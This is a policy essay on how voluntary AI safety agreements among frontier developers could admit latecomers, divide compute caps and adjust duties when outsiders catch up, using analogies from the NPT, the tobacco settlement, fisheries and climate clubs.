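In 2023, Alaga and Schuett knew of only one organisation that seemed able to do the job, ARC Evals, now METR. By late 2026 there were more candidates. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four will get access to internal models and other material, such as training data, and OpenAI expects public reports from the assessments. METR has also worked inside Anthropic, so two of the leading developers already share an evaluator.

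These arrangements lack a link between the developers. ITPro mentions no right for METR to warn Anthropic about a dangerous OpenAI model, and no promise by either company to pause after such a warning. OpenAI also says it will keep working with several evaluators, which is closer to Alaga and Schuett's variation with many auditors than to one with a single shared auditor. To turn METR's separate contracts into an agreement that newcomers could join, both companies would have to add the same warning and pausing clauses, and METR would have to offer those clauses to the next developer that asked.

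## Terms for latecomers: cut-off dates, grandfathering and shares

A newcomer that completes an accession procedure still has to decide whether the terms are worth signing. Founders often give themselves better terms than they offer later entrants. Grandfathering means giving those present at a cut-off date easier rules or a guaranteed share of whatever the agreement limits.

Founders ask for grandfathering because they have something to lose and can refuse to sign. An agreement that capped every training run at 10²⁷ FLOP would waste much of the money a developer had spent on a data centre built for a 10²⁸ FLOP run. If the cap exempts data centres that existed on 1 January 2027, the developer may sign. The other founders can accept this fairly easily, since much of the burden falls on companies that are not in the negotiations.

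But latecomers can also refuse to sign. When the fourth company reaches the frontier in 2028, it will compare the terms with what it could do alone. The exemption that persuaded the three founders to sign in 2027 lets them keep larger data centres than the newcomer could build under the agreement, which gives the newcomer a reason to stay out.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and 1 January 1967

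The best-known cut-off date is in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968. Article IX, in the text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualified, namely the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had first tested in October 1964. They could keep their weapons but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other party had to promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept international inspections, and in return it could share in peaceful nuclear technology.

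Any state can join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at any time, but one that first tested a nuclear weapon after the cut-off date can join only by giving up its weapons. The parties could move the date by amending the treaty, but an amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so each state that benefits from the date can veto a change to it. An amendment also takes effect only for the states that ratify it.

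India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and tested a nuclear device in 1974. It tested again in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. In June the UN Security Council condemned the tests in *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security*. It declared that neither country could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state and urged both to join the treaty "without delay and without conditions". Neither country joined. In explaining a vote, the Permanent Mission of India to the UN (2025) said that India could not accept a call to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

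The members also relaxed the penalties for staying out. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of nuclear material and equipment, agreed in September 2008 to allow nuclear trade with India again. Squassoni (2008), in *Missed Opportunity*, called the decision a serious blow to non-proliferation and attributed it to enormous pressure from President Bush. India thus got much of the civilian trade that the treaty offers its members, while keeping its weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, China has since argued that countries should still have to join the treaty before they can join the suppliers' group.

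Israel never signed either, and most experts believe it has nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Four states outside the original five are therefore nuclear-armed.

India has always said that it stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty discriminates between nuclear haves and have-nots. *NPT@50*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, argues from archival documents that India used this idealistic language to cover its pursuit of national interests, and that many people in India wanted the country to have the bomb. Better terms might not have persuaded India to join. France and China were slow to join even on the best terms available. Both qualified as nuclear-weapon states from the start but joined only in 1992.

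The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done better than its critics suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa dismantled its six weapons and joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state in 1991, so a latecomer can accept the lesser status if it comes to value membership more than its weapons. However, most countries had no weapons programme to give up when they joined.

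Unequal terms can cause resentment among members too. The May 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without an agreed text, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail*. A campaigner quoted there blamed the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies for blocking disarmament and expanding their arsenals.

A safety agreement with a cut-off date like this would divide developers into two classes, such as those that had trained a model above 10²⁷ FLOP before January 2027 and those that had not. The terms might suit small companies that never expected to train such a model. A company that trained one later would be in India's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the founders would have no equivalent of the Security Council to back them.

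### The exempt shares in the 1998 tobacco settlement

The second case involves companies. In November 1998, 46 American states settled lawsuits against the four largest cigarette makers (Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard) over the cost of treating smokers. The companies agreed to limit their advertising and make annual payments for ever, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement*. The contract (R.J. Reynolds, *Master Settlement Agreement*, 2024) binds only the states and manufacturers that signed it. The big companies raised their prices by about 45 cents a pack almost at once, so cigarette makers outside the settlement could undercut them.

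The drafters used an exempt market share to draw in the smaller makers. A company that joined within 90 days of the settlement owed payments only on sales above a certain share of the national market:

exempt share = the larger of (its market share in 1998) and (1.25 × its market share in 1997)

A maker with 1% of the market in 1997 and 1.1% in 1998 therefore had an exempt share of 1.25%. If it grew to 2%, it paid on the remaining 0.75%. The settlement treated both earlier shares as zero for a company that joined after the 90 days, so that company paid on every cigarette. Liggett, an old company that joined in time, gained an exemption of about 1.65% of the market and has kept that advantage over the big four and every later entrant.

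The deadline gave small companies that existed in 1998 a strong reason to sign quickly. A company founded in 2000 could not benefit from it, and could either join and pay on all its sales or stay out. More companies joined over the years, and an overview from the Finnish anti-smoking group Suomen ASH (2019) describes their number as fluid.

The drafters also protected members that lost customers to outsiders, by reducing what the members owed the states:

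market share loss = (members' combined share in 1997 − 2 percentage points) − members' combined share in the year concerned

cut in payments = 3 × market share loss, for losses up to 16⅔ points

The cut is 50% at a loss of 16⅔ points. Beyond that it grows more slowly, reaching 100% only if the members lose the whole market. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *NPM Adjustment & Model Statute* lists two further conditions for the cut: the four original companies must have shipped fewer cigarettes than in 1997, and an economic firm must have found the settlement to be a significant cause of the lost share.

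Outsiders sold about 0.4% of American cigarettes in 1997 and about 8% in 2003, so the members' share fell from 99.6% to 92%. The loss, counted from 97.6%, was 5.6 points, and the cut was three times that, or 16.8%. The disputed cut for 2003 was about $1.1 billion.

A state could avoid its share of the cut by passing a model law to counter the outsiders' price advantage and enforcing it diligently. The other states then had to absorb that share, so each state had a strong financial reason to legislate. These laws require a manufacturer that has not joined to pay into escrow, an account held by a third party, for each cigarette it sells in the state. In the Northern Mariana Islands, a US territory, such manufacturers sign the CNMI Office of the Attorney General's *Escrow Agreement* (2019). The rate rose from about 19 cents a pack in 1999 to about 38 cents from 2007, before adjustment for inflation.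 The state can draw on the money if it wins a claim against the manufacturer, which otherwise gets it back after 25 years.

The first version of the law had a loophole. A manufacturer could reclaim any part of its deposit in a state that exceeded what the state would have received if the manufacturer had been a member. Since the settlement divides each member's payments among all the states in fixed proportions, a company that sold only in a state entitled to 2% could reclaim about 98% of its deposit. Outsiders concentrated their sales in a few states and kept their prices low. Over the next few years the states closed the loophole and passed further laws banning brands whose makers did not comply. The outsiders' market share then fell back.

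The word "diligently" caused years of disputes. CSP Daily News' *Tobacco Cos. Forge Deal Over MSA Disputes* reports that Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard reached a settlement with 19 states that released $4 billion to the states. A later deal, the California Attorney General's *NPM Adjustment Settlement Agreement*, still had to provide for arbitrations covering 2004 to 2015.

Many existing companies joined because of the exempt share, but the settlement did not restrain new competitors until legislatures had passed escrow laws and then fixed flaws in them. A private AI agreement could copy the exempt share and the cut in members' duties, but it could not make an outsider pay into escrow.

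Founders could, however, improve on the deadline by counting the 90 days separately for each company, for example from when it first trains a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. A company founded in 2028 would then have the same chance to earn good terms as one that existed in 2027.

### The new member problem in fisheries

Fisheries have a harder version of the problem, because founders and newcomers take fish from the same stock. Many valuable fish, including tuna, swim between coastal waters and the high seas, where any country may send boats. The countries that fish a stock set up a regional organisation that limits the total catch and divides it among the members. When another country's fleet arrives, the members have to accept smaller shares or leave the newcomer outside the organisation.

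The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement (Centre for International Law, *Agreement for the Implementation of the Provisions of the United Nations Convention*, 1995) requires existing members to accommodate new ones. Under Article 8, any country with a "real interest" in a fishery may join, and members may not set terms that exclude it or discriminate against it. Only countries that join or agree to apply the rules may fish. Article 10 requires members to agree on how to accommodate new members. Article 11 requires them to weigh factors including the state of the stock, current fishing levels, each country's contribution to conservation and research, and the needs of coastal communities and developing countries, but none of these articles sets a share for new members.

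Under Article 17, a country that stays out still has a duty to cooperate and must not license its boats to fish the regulated stock. But the consent rule limits this too, because a country that has not joined the 1995 agreement can argue that none of its articles apply to it.

The economists Veijo Kaitala and Gordon Munro showed in 1997 how generosity to new members could prevent an organisation from ever forming. *The conservation and management of highly migratory and straddling fish stocks*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), illustrates their argument with an example. Four countries cut their catch for seven years so that an overfished stock can recover. In the eighth year, as they begin to benefit, a fifth country applies to join. It agrees to follow every rule and asks for a proportional share of the catch, free of charge. It would then get a full return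 on an investment the other four made. If the four expect this from the start, they may do better to keep overfishing.

This free rider obeys all the rules, so enforcement does not help. Founders can reduce the problem only by giving newcomers less or charging them for entry, but either change makes joining less attractive.

Existing members have mostly chosen to give newcomers less. In 1999 the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization warned prospective members that its stocks were fully allocated "for the foreseeable future". Newcomers could expect to fish only stocks that had no quotas yet, or to share a small allocation set aside for "others". The organisation for the northeast Atlantic prepared similar guidance. According to FAO, the members interpret a just and reasonable share as largely "what is left over".

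As an alternative, experts at a meeting in Norway discussed letting newcomers buy fishing quota from existing members. The founders would get a return on their sacrifice and the total catch would stay the same. But developing countries with new fleets might not be able to afford it, and FAO saw no obvious solution for them.

Outsiders have damaged fishing agreements. Australia, New Zealand and Japan set up a commission for southern bluefin tuna in 1994. It succeeded at first but later nearly broke down, partly because fleets from non-member countries took its members by surprise. On the South Tasman Rise, south of Australia, four foreign boats appeared in the 1999–2000 season in a fishery that Australia and New Zealand had just begun to manage together. The boats left under diplomatic pressure, but unverified accounts suggest they may have caught 6,200 tonnes of orange roughy, about three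 times the annual limit. Two years later the fishery's total catch was under 190 tonnes. The foreign boats were only part of the cause, because Australia and New Zealand had also exceeded their own limits.

The organisations' general record is poor. Mongabay's *Study finds more laggards than leaders among high seas fisheries managers* (2025) reports that 16 of them scored an average of 45.5 out of 100 when rated on 100 questions about management. On average, more than half of the stocks they target are overexploited or collapsed. The new member problem is one of several causes.

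### Why the seventh member breaks the agreement

A simple model shows why the number of members matters. Suppose cooperation in a fishery is worth 100 a year in total, the members share it equally, and a country that abandons the catch limits earns 15.

If members split 100 equally and each could get 15 by leaving, the agreement can hold at most six members (100 ÷ 15 = 6.7). With four members, each gets 25 and nobody wants to leave. With six, each gets 16.7, which is still better than 15. With seven, each gets 14.3, so every member would do better by leaving.

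Turning the seventh country away does not save the agreement if that country fishes anyway. If the 15 it earns comes out of the same stock, the six members share the remaining 85 and get 14.2 each, which is also less than the 15 the newcomer earns outside. The newcomer can therefore break the agreement whether or not it is admitted.

Dividing the catch differently does not help either, because seven countries that each require at least 15 would need at least 105 in total. The founders can keep seven members only by making cooperation more valuable or defection less profitable. If a defector could earn only 14, for example because it had trouble selling its fish, seven members with 14.3 each would stay.

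Unequal shares help when the newcomer is weak. If the seventh country could earn only 8 on its own, the founders could keep 15.2 each and offer it 8.8, and everyone would gain by staying. A newcomer with a small fleet may accept this share, but once its fleet is large, it will want at least 15. This is a good reason to admit newcomers early.

The same example can include the cost of rebuilding a stock. Suppose four founders each give up 6 to rebuild it, then share the 100 equally. Each gets 25, or 19 after the cost. If a fifth country then joins free, each share falls to 20 and each founder is left with 14, less than the 15 it could have earned without any restraint. But if the newcomer pays 4.8, a fifth of the total cost of 24, and the founders divide that money equally, all five end up with 15.2. The entry fee makes the agreement worth starting for the founders, and the newcomer is still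 slightly better off inside it.

In real fisheries, though, the value of cooperation changes as countries join, and some countries can earn more alone than others. More detailed models give even less encouraging results. FAO cites work by Pedro Pintassilgo and Marko Lindroos, who found that if members can only persuade outsiders to join, an agreement that includes everyone often cannot hold together when there are more than two countries.

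### Dividing a cap on training compute

A pacing agreement that caps the size of each training run does not need shares, because every signatory, old or new, can have the same limit. But a company could stay under such a cap while doing many runs at once, and each new signatory would add to the total amount of training. Signatories that want to limit that total have to cap it and divide it among themselves, so they face the same difficulty as the fishing countries.

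Suppose the three developers in the running example agree in January 2027 to cap their combined training compute at 10²⁸ FLOP a year, or 100 units of 10²⁶ FLOP. In 2026, company A used 50 units, B used 30 and C used 20. The fourth company, D, had just been founded and used none. D uses 20 units in 2027 and asks to join in January 2028. If it stays out, it can afford to use 40 units that year. The table shows the results of four ways to divide the cap.

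| Method | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past use (2026) | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Equal shares | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Reserve of 10 for newcomers, the rest by past use | 45 | 27 | 18 | 10 | 100 |
| Phased-in duties, 2028 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| Phased-in duties, from 2030 | 40 | 24 | 16 | 20 | 100 |

**Past use** would be the easiest method for the founders to agree on, but D would refuse it at once because D would have to stop training. The signatories could use figures for 2027 instead, which would give D 20 of 120 units, or about 17% of the cap. But this rewards a company for training as much as it can in the year before it joins. Founders have the same incentive before an agreement starts. In December 1997, Australia and New Zealand agreed on a catch limit of 2,100 tonnes for the South Tasman Rise, starting the following March, and the Australian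 fleet reportedly caught more than 2,000 tonnes before then. The reference year should therefore be over before talks begin.

**Equal shares** would give D more than the other divisions, though still less than the 40 units it could use on its own. A would refuse because it would lose half its compute, and the agreement would probably never start without A. Each newcomer would also reduce everyone's share, to 20 units with five members and 16.7 with six, and founders might oppose applicants for this reason alone.

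**A reserve for newcomers.** The founders give up a small part of their shares before they know who will ask for it. Governments have done this in pollution markets. The European Union set aside 5% of its emission allowances for new entrants between 2013 and 2020, and the American acid rain programme held back 2.8% of its allowances each year for sale, partly so that new power plants could buy them. D would probably refuse a reserve of 10 units, which is half of what it used in 2027. The reserve would suit a smaller newcomer better. But if three arrived at once, as xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did in 2023, they would have to divide the 10 units among them.

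**Phased-in duties.** D keeps its 20 units on top of the cap in 2028, half of them count towards the cap in 2029, and all of them count from 2030. The Montreal Protocol took a similar approach when it gave many developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits. Phasing in the duties is the easiest offer for D to accept. B and C may object because the total in 2028 is 20% over the cap, which defeats part of the cap's purpose just as a new company reaches the frontier. C can also complain that by 2030 it would have fewer units than D, even though it had kept to the limits for a year longer.

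None of these methods gives D the 40 units it could have outside the agreement, so D would need another reason to join. One possible reason is that the founders will keep to the cap only if D does. Racing three richer, unrestrained rivals might be worse for D than having 20 units under a cap that holds. But if D expects the founders to keep to the cap whatever it does, it gains by staying out.

Fisheries agreements are an imperfect model because a fishing country that stays out can lose access to the fish or the market, whereas nobody can exclude an AI developer from the safety that others' restraint produces. The founders' sacrifice is also harder to value than a smaller catch, so an entry fee would be hard to set. The fee could be a contribution to shared safety research, which the Frontier Model Forum already asks of its members.

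If companies could trade their shares of compute, a latecomer, D, could buy 10 units from an incumbent, A, which might prefer the money if it had fewer promising experiments to run. A could also refuse to sell to a rival, so the agreement would have to require it to offer part of its share each year, ideally in an auction run by an outside body. Competition law would still apply to rivals that divide up compute, and critics would say that the cap protects incumbents.

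A better compromise might be a founders' share that shrinks on a fixed timetable. The three founders could start in 2027 with 90 units, divided by past use, and lose 10 each year to a common pool. In 2028 the pool would hold 20 units, the amount D used the year before, while A would still have 40, B 24 and C 16. By 2030 the founders would have 60 guaranteed units, and 40 would be open to any signatory through an auction. A would get a reward for signing early and a few years to adjust, and a company founded in 2029 would know that the founders' advantage would end. A would be the most likely to object, since its guaranteed share would fall from 45 units to 30 in three years, and it might leave before then. The founders could discourage that by requiring any company that leaves and later returns to apply as a newcomer, with no guaranteed share.

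## Clauses that change members' duties when an outsider catches up

The fourth company in the running example gains by staying out if it expects the founders to restrain themselves regardless of what it does. The founders can change that expectation by making their own duties depend on what outsiders do.

Four kinds of clause can change members' duties when an outsider catches up. A minimum participation clause can apply only at the start or throughout the agreement. A reopener leads to new talks. A matching clause lets each signatory drop to the outsider's standard, and a withdrawal clause lets a signatory leave, usually after a notice period.

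### Treaty rules on who must join first

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 could take effect only after at least eleven parties had ratified it, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The American delegation reportedly asked for a 90% threshold, which could have let a single large consumer such as Japan block the treaty. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its text allowed.

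The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, needed 55 ratifications to take effect, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the remaining industrialised countries accounted for 63.9% of those emissions with Russia and only 46.5% without it, so Russia alone could block the treaty. Russia ratified in November 2004, six months after the European Union had agreed to terms for its entry into the WTO, and many observers thought the two were connected. A high threshold keeps early joiners from having to act alone, but it gives the last large holdout a lot of bargaining power.

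Both rules applied only at the start. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed for it to take effect, unless its text provides otherwise. Signatories to a safety agreement who want their duties to lapse when an outsider catches up must therefore say so in the agreement.

Parties to the Kyoto Protocol could leave only after three years and with a year's notice. Canada gave notice in December 2011. Its environment minister argued that the treaty could not work without the United States and China, the two largest emitters. The argument was accurate, but Canada was also far above its own emissions target, and leaving spared it the cost of making up the difference.

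A 1930 naval treaty contains a clause closer to what a pacing agreement would need. The United States, Britain and Japan limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept the limits. Article 21 let any of the three exceed its limits if it judged that an outsider's new construction materially affected its national security. The other two could then expand in proportion.

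### The competitor clauses of OpenAI and Anthropic

Two leading AI developers have published clauses of this kind in their own safety policies. The clauses create no obligations between the two companies, but they show what developers are willing to promise while rivals are not bound by similar commitments.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards for a High or Critical capability if another developer releases a system with that capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and provide information to support that claim.

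The framework also has OpenAI's internal safety group consider the risk that other companies' models already create when it decides whether safeguards are good enough. An outsider's careless release could therefore affect an ordinary decision without the public announcement that the matching clause requires.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it in April 2025. OpenAI still linked to that version of the framework on 1 September 2026 in *Path to Astra*, which named the company's first model at the Critical level. In the framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way, so the clause may change.

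Anthropic's clauses are in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that come with a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automated research. Anthropic makes three promises:

- If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lasts only while Anthropic believes that it has "a significant lead".
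- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Neither of the first two promises covers a careless newcomer. Once the newcomer is close to a highly capable model, Anthropic no longer has clear evidence of being alone, so the first promise does not apply. The second does not apply either, even if every other competitor is careful, because the newcomer cannot make a strong safety argument. Anthropic would keep its planned security and monitoring measures, which do not depend on rivals, and writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it would not be committed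 to delay.

Anthropic made the change in February 2026, reasoning that a company pausing alone could leave the least careful developers to set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives a second justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a supporter who had pushed for the change added that earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A critic replying to the post on LessWrong called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The critic is more persuasive, because a company that must rewrite its policy in public before proceeding faces more scrutiny than one whose policy already permits it.

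These clauses now matter in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its automated research threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. A document published a day earlier stated that its newest released model had not met the threshold. The latest entry Zinner found on Anthropic's policy page was its August risk report, which suggests that version 3.4 was still in force.

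The first promise probably does not bind Anthropic now, though the company is still evaluating what the determination implies. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, a Romanian report based on AFP, writes that the main American developers are often only a few months apart and that Anthropic estimates its lead over the large Chinese developers at six to twelve months. Anthropic therefore seems to be going beyond the clause by adding six weeks before the main training of each new model, a measure it will review in January.

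A promise to delay that depends on having a lead also has an odd effect on incentives, because a company owes no delay until it is well ahead. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

### When the signatories' share falls from 90% to 85%

Suppose the three developers in the running example owe each other the 60-day wait only while they do at least 90% of the world's frontier training, measured in FLOP over the past year. They have used 102 units of 10²⁶ FLOP. The fourth company is the only outsider, and it waits 14 days before using a new model in research. The signatories' share is:

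share = signatories' compute ÷ (signatories' compute + outsider's compute)

The signatories' share falls below 90% when the outsider uses more than a ninth of their total, which is 11.3 units here. On 1 March 2028 an auditor confirms that the fourth company has used 18 units, so the share is 102 ÷ 120, or 85%. The average signatory has used 34 units, nearly twice as much as the fourth company. The table shows what each clause would do if it were the only one in the agreement.

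| Clause | What the signatories owe after 1 March | What restores the 60 days for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum participation | No wait | The share returns to 90% |
| Reopener, with 60 days of talks | 60 days until 30 April, then whatever the talks or the default rule provide | A new agreement |
| Matching | Each may drop to 14 days | The newcomer waits 60 days |
| Withdrawal, with 90 days' notice | 60 days, but a company that gives notice at once is free from 30 May | That company rejoins |

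Under the minimum participation clause, the newcomer can restore the wait by signing, which raises the share to 100%. But the signatories can also restore it by training more. With the newcomer at 18 units, they would need 162, an increase of 59%, which would defeat the purpose of an agreement to slow down. The Montreal and Kyoto rules avoided this problem by using fixed reference years, but here a company founded after the reference year would count as zero. The agreement could instead compare the outsider's compute with the signatories' compute on the day they signed.

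The reopener's effect depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the wait continues by default, a signatory that likes the existing terms can refuse to change them. If the wait ends by default, the reopener is a minimum participation clause with a two-month delay. The Montreal Protocol took the first approach with its planned 50% cut, which would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of the parties' consumption, decided otherwise.

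The matching clause depends on the newcomer's behavior as well as its size. If the newcomer voluntarily waited 60 days, the signatories would have no shorter wait to match. With a floor like OpenAI's, they would have to remain more protective than the newcomer, so they would wait at least 15 days.

Withdrawal frees only the company that leaves, so it looks the mildest, but it could end the agreement. If the largest signatory has 42 of the signatories' 102 units and leaves, the remaining two have 60 of the 120 units in total. Half of frontier training would then go on without limits, and the remaining two would probably leave too.

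### Why a newcomer might join, and why members might want out

These clauses make signing less risky for a developer. One that fears a newcomer will overtake it while it is bound by a limit may refuse to sign a permanent agreement but accept a conditional one. More companies may then join at the start, and the limit may hold for years before anyone triggers the clause.

These clauses can also make staying out less attractive. Suppose there are three founders, and a newcomer values the outcome at 10 if it races while they wait, 6 if all four wait, and 4 if nobody waits. If the founders will wait regardless, the newcomer stays out, because 10 is more than 6. If they will stop waiting unless it joins, it gets 6 by joining and 4 by staying out, so it joins. The threat is believable only if the founders would carry it out. An automatic clause helps because nobody has to decide to resume racing,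 though the founders could still agree to waive it.

However, a newcomer that values an open race at 7 would stay out anyway, perhaps because it thinks its researchers are better or doubts that AI is dangerous. The founders would then lose their agreement because of the company least interested in safety. A newcomer that does want an agreement can also exploit the clause by demanding concessions for its signature, as Russia could under the Kyoto rules. And the clause puts no pressure on a company while it is small, because its decision to join or stay out does not move the share across the line.

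The larger danger is that a signatory could declare too early, and on weak evidence, that an outsider has caught up. It would have a reason to do so because the declaration would lift costs. Under Anthropic's old policy, according to GovAI, companies had a reason to stay quiet because declaring a threshold added costs. A signatory could also help the outsider catch up. Several AI developers sell cloud computing, and one of them could profit by renting the fourth company another 10 units, which would lower the signatories' share of compute. The agreement should therefore count compute that a signatory supplies to an outsider separately, and bar that signatory from relying on the resulting fall in the share.

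Drafters can limit the damage by loosening duties gradually, as the tobacco settlement did with its members' payments. The three developers could shorten the wait by six days for every point below 90%, with a minimum of 14 days:

wait in days = 60 − 6 × (90 − share in %)

If the newcomer's share were 85%, the signatories would wait 30 days. The newcomer would still get some protection from their restraint, so it would have less reason to join than under an all-or-nothing clause. But a careless newcomer could not end the wait, and a signatory that exaggerated the newcomer's share by one point would shorten its wait by only six days. This arrangement is probably better for a safety agreement, because the founders cannot know in advance whether the newcomer will respond to a threat.

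### Who certifies the trigger

In the 1930 naval treaty, each country judged for itself whether an outsider's shipbuilding threatened it. OpenAI and Anthropic also judge for themselves under their own policies. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision after a recommendation from its safety group, and a designated Anthropic officer interprets that company's policy. This is tolerable in a company's own policy, but in an agreement it would let any signatory release itself from its duties.

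A vote among the signatories would stop one company from acting alone, but it would not help if all of them wanted to stop waiting, since nobody would then contest a doubtful claim that an outsider had caught up. The decision should therefore rest with an outside body that publishes its reasons. Anthropic's policy supports this in principle, suggesting that independent bodies might review developers' safety arguments through voluntary mechanisms until governments take over.

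Even a well-informed outside reviewer may not reach a clear answer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data, and concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed its threshold by 15 July. Zinner adds that METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, below the threshold of 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. A certifier examining an outsider would have far less information. A share of compute is easier to estimate than a speed-up in research, which is one reason to prefer it as the trigger.

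The certifier also needs a rule for doubtful cases. If it wrongly finds that the newcomer has caught up, the signatories may drop a limit that is hard to restore, whereas the opposite mistake only makes them wait a little longer, since the certifier can look again in three months. The signatory that wants relief should therefore have to prove its case, perhaps over two quarters in a row. A finding that the newcomer has caught up could also expire after six months unless the certifier renews it, so that the full wait returns if the newcomer falls back.

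A newcomer that refuses to share information makes it harder to tell whether it has caught up. In 1938, Japan, which had left the naval talks, would not disclose what battleships it was building, so Britain, France and the United States raised their own limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000. Japan was in fact building ships of more than 60,000 tons. A developer's silence is weaker evidence, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep their training runs secret. The certifier could ask for independent evidence of scale, such as chip purchases or a data centre's power supply, before counting silence against the newcomer.

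## Membership benefits and what trade associations achieved with them

Under a conditional clause, a newcomer that stays out risks an open race. The founders can also give it a reason to join by offering members something that outsiders cannot get. Economists call such a group a club. Its members share the cost of something they can all use and can keep others out, as a golf club does with its course.

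In the earlier example, the newcomer valued racing alone at 10 and a wait by all four at 6. If the founders would wait regardless, the newcomer would join only for a benefit worth more than 4. If they would stop waiting unless it joined, even a newcomer that valued an open race at 7 would join for a benefit worth slightly more than 1. Founders who use a conditional clause can therefore offer a smaller benefit.

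### The climate club

The economist William Nordhaus applied the idea to climate treaties in *Climate Clubs* (2015), which sets four conditions for a successful club. The members must have a resource they can share, and each must gain from membership after paying its dues. They must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves, and every member must want to stay. An ordinary climate treaty fails the third condition, because a country that keeps polluting still benefits when others cut their emissions.

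His theory predicts that treaties without penalties will have few members. As more countries join, the carbon price that is best for the group rises further above the price each would choose alone, so each country has more reason to leave. If the countries are identical, only groups of two or three are stable. Ten such countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level.

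In Nordhaus's climate club, members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He calculated what the United States would gain by joining if all the other rich countries were members and the price was $25 a ton. The table gives net benefits in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| Tariff on outsiders | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
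| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

The United States would lose $15.6 billion a year to other countries' tariffs if it stayed outside the club, but if it joined, it would gain $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders.

Nordhaus then divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 with tariffs from zero to 10%. No region joined without a tariff. At $25 a ton, a 1% tariff left six regions outside, and at $50, a 6% tariff left only two outside. At $100, some regions stayed out even at the highest tariff, and at medium tariffs the $100 target led to a lower average carbon price than the $50 target. Most regions preferred to pay the tariff, and the few members bought too little from them for the tariff to hurt.

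The result suggests that a pacing agreement can be too strict. If companies lose more from a 60-day wait than they gain from membership, a 30-day wait that more of them accept may produce more restraint overall.

These figures come from a model in which outsiders never retaliate, and a small club of real countries might well provoke retaliation. A private club has a more basic problem, because companies cannot levy tariffs. They could press suppliers to refuse a newcomer, but that raises legal questions. Otherwise they can only withhold what they produce themselves. This is a weaker tool because members that shut out a newcomer lose whatever it would have contributed, whereas a modest tariff earns money for the country that charges it.

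### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Trade associations have run clubs without tariffs for decades. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created a set of safety and environmental codes called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt them.

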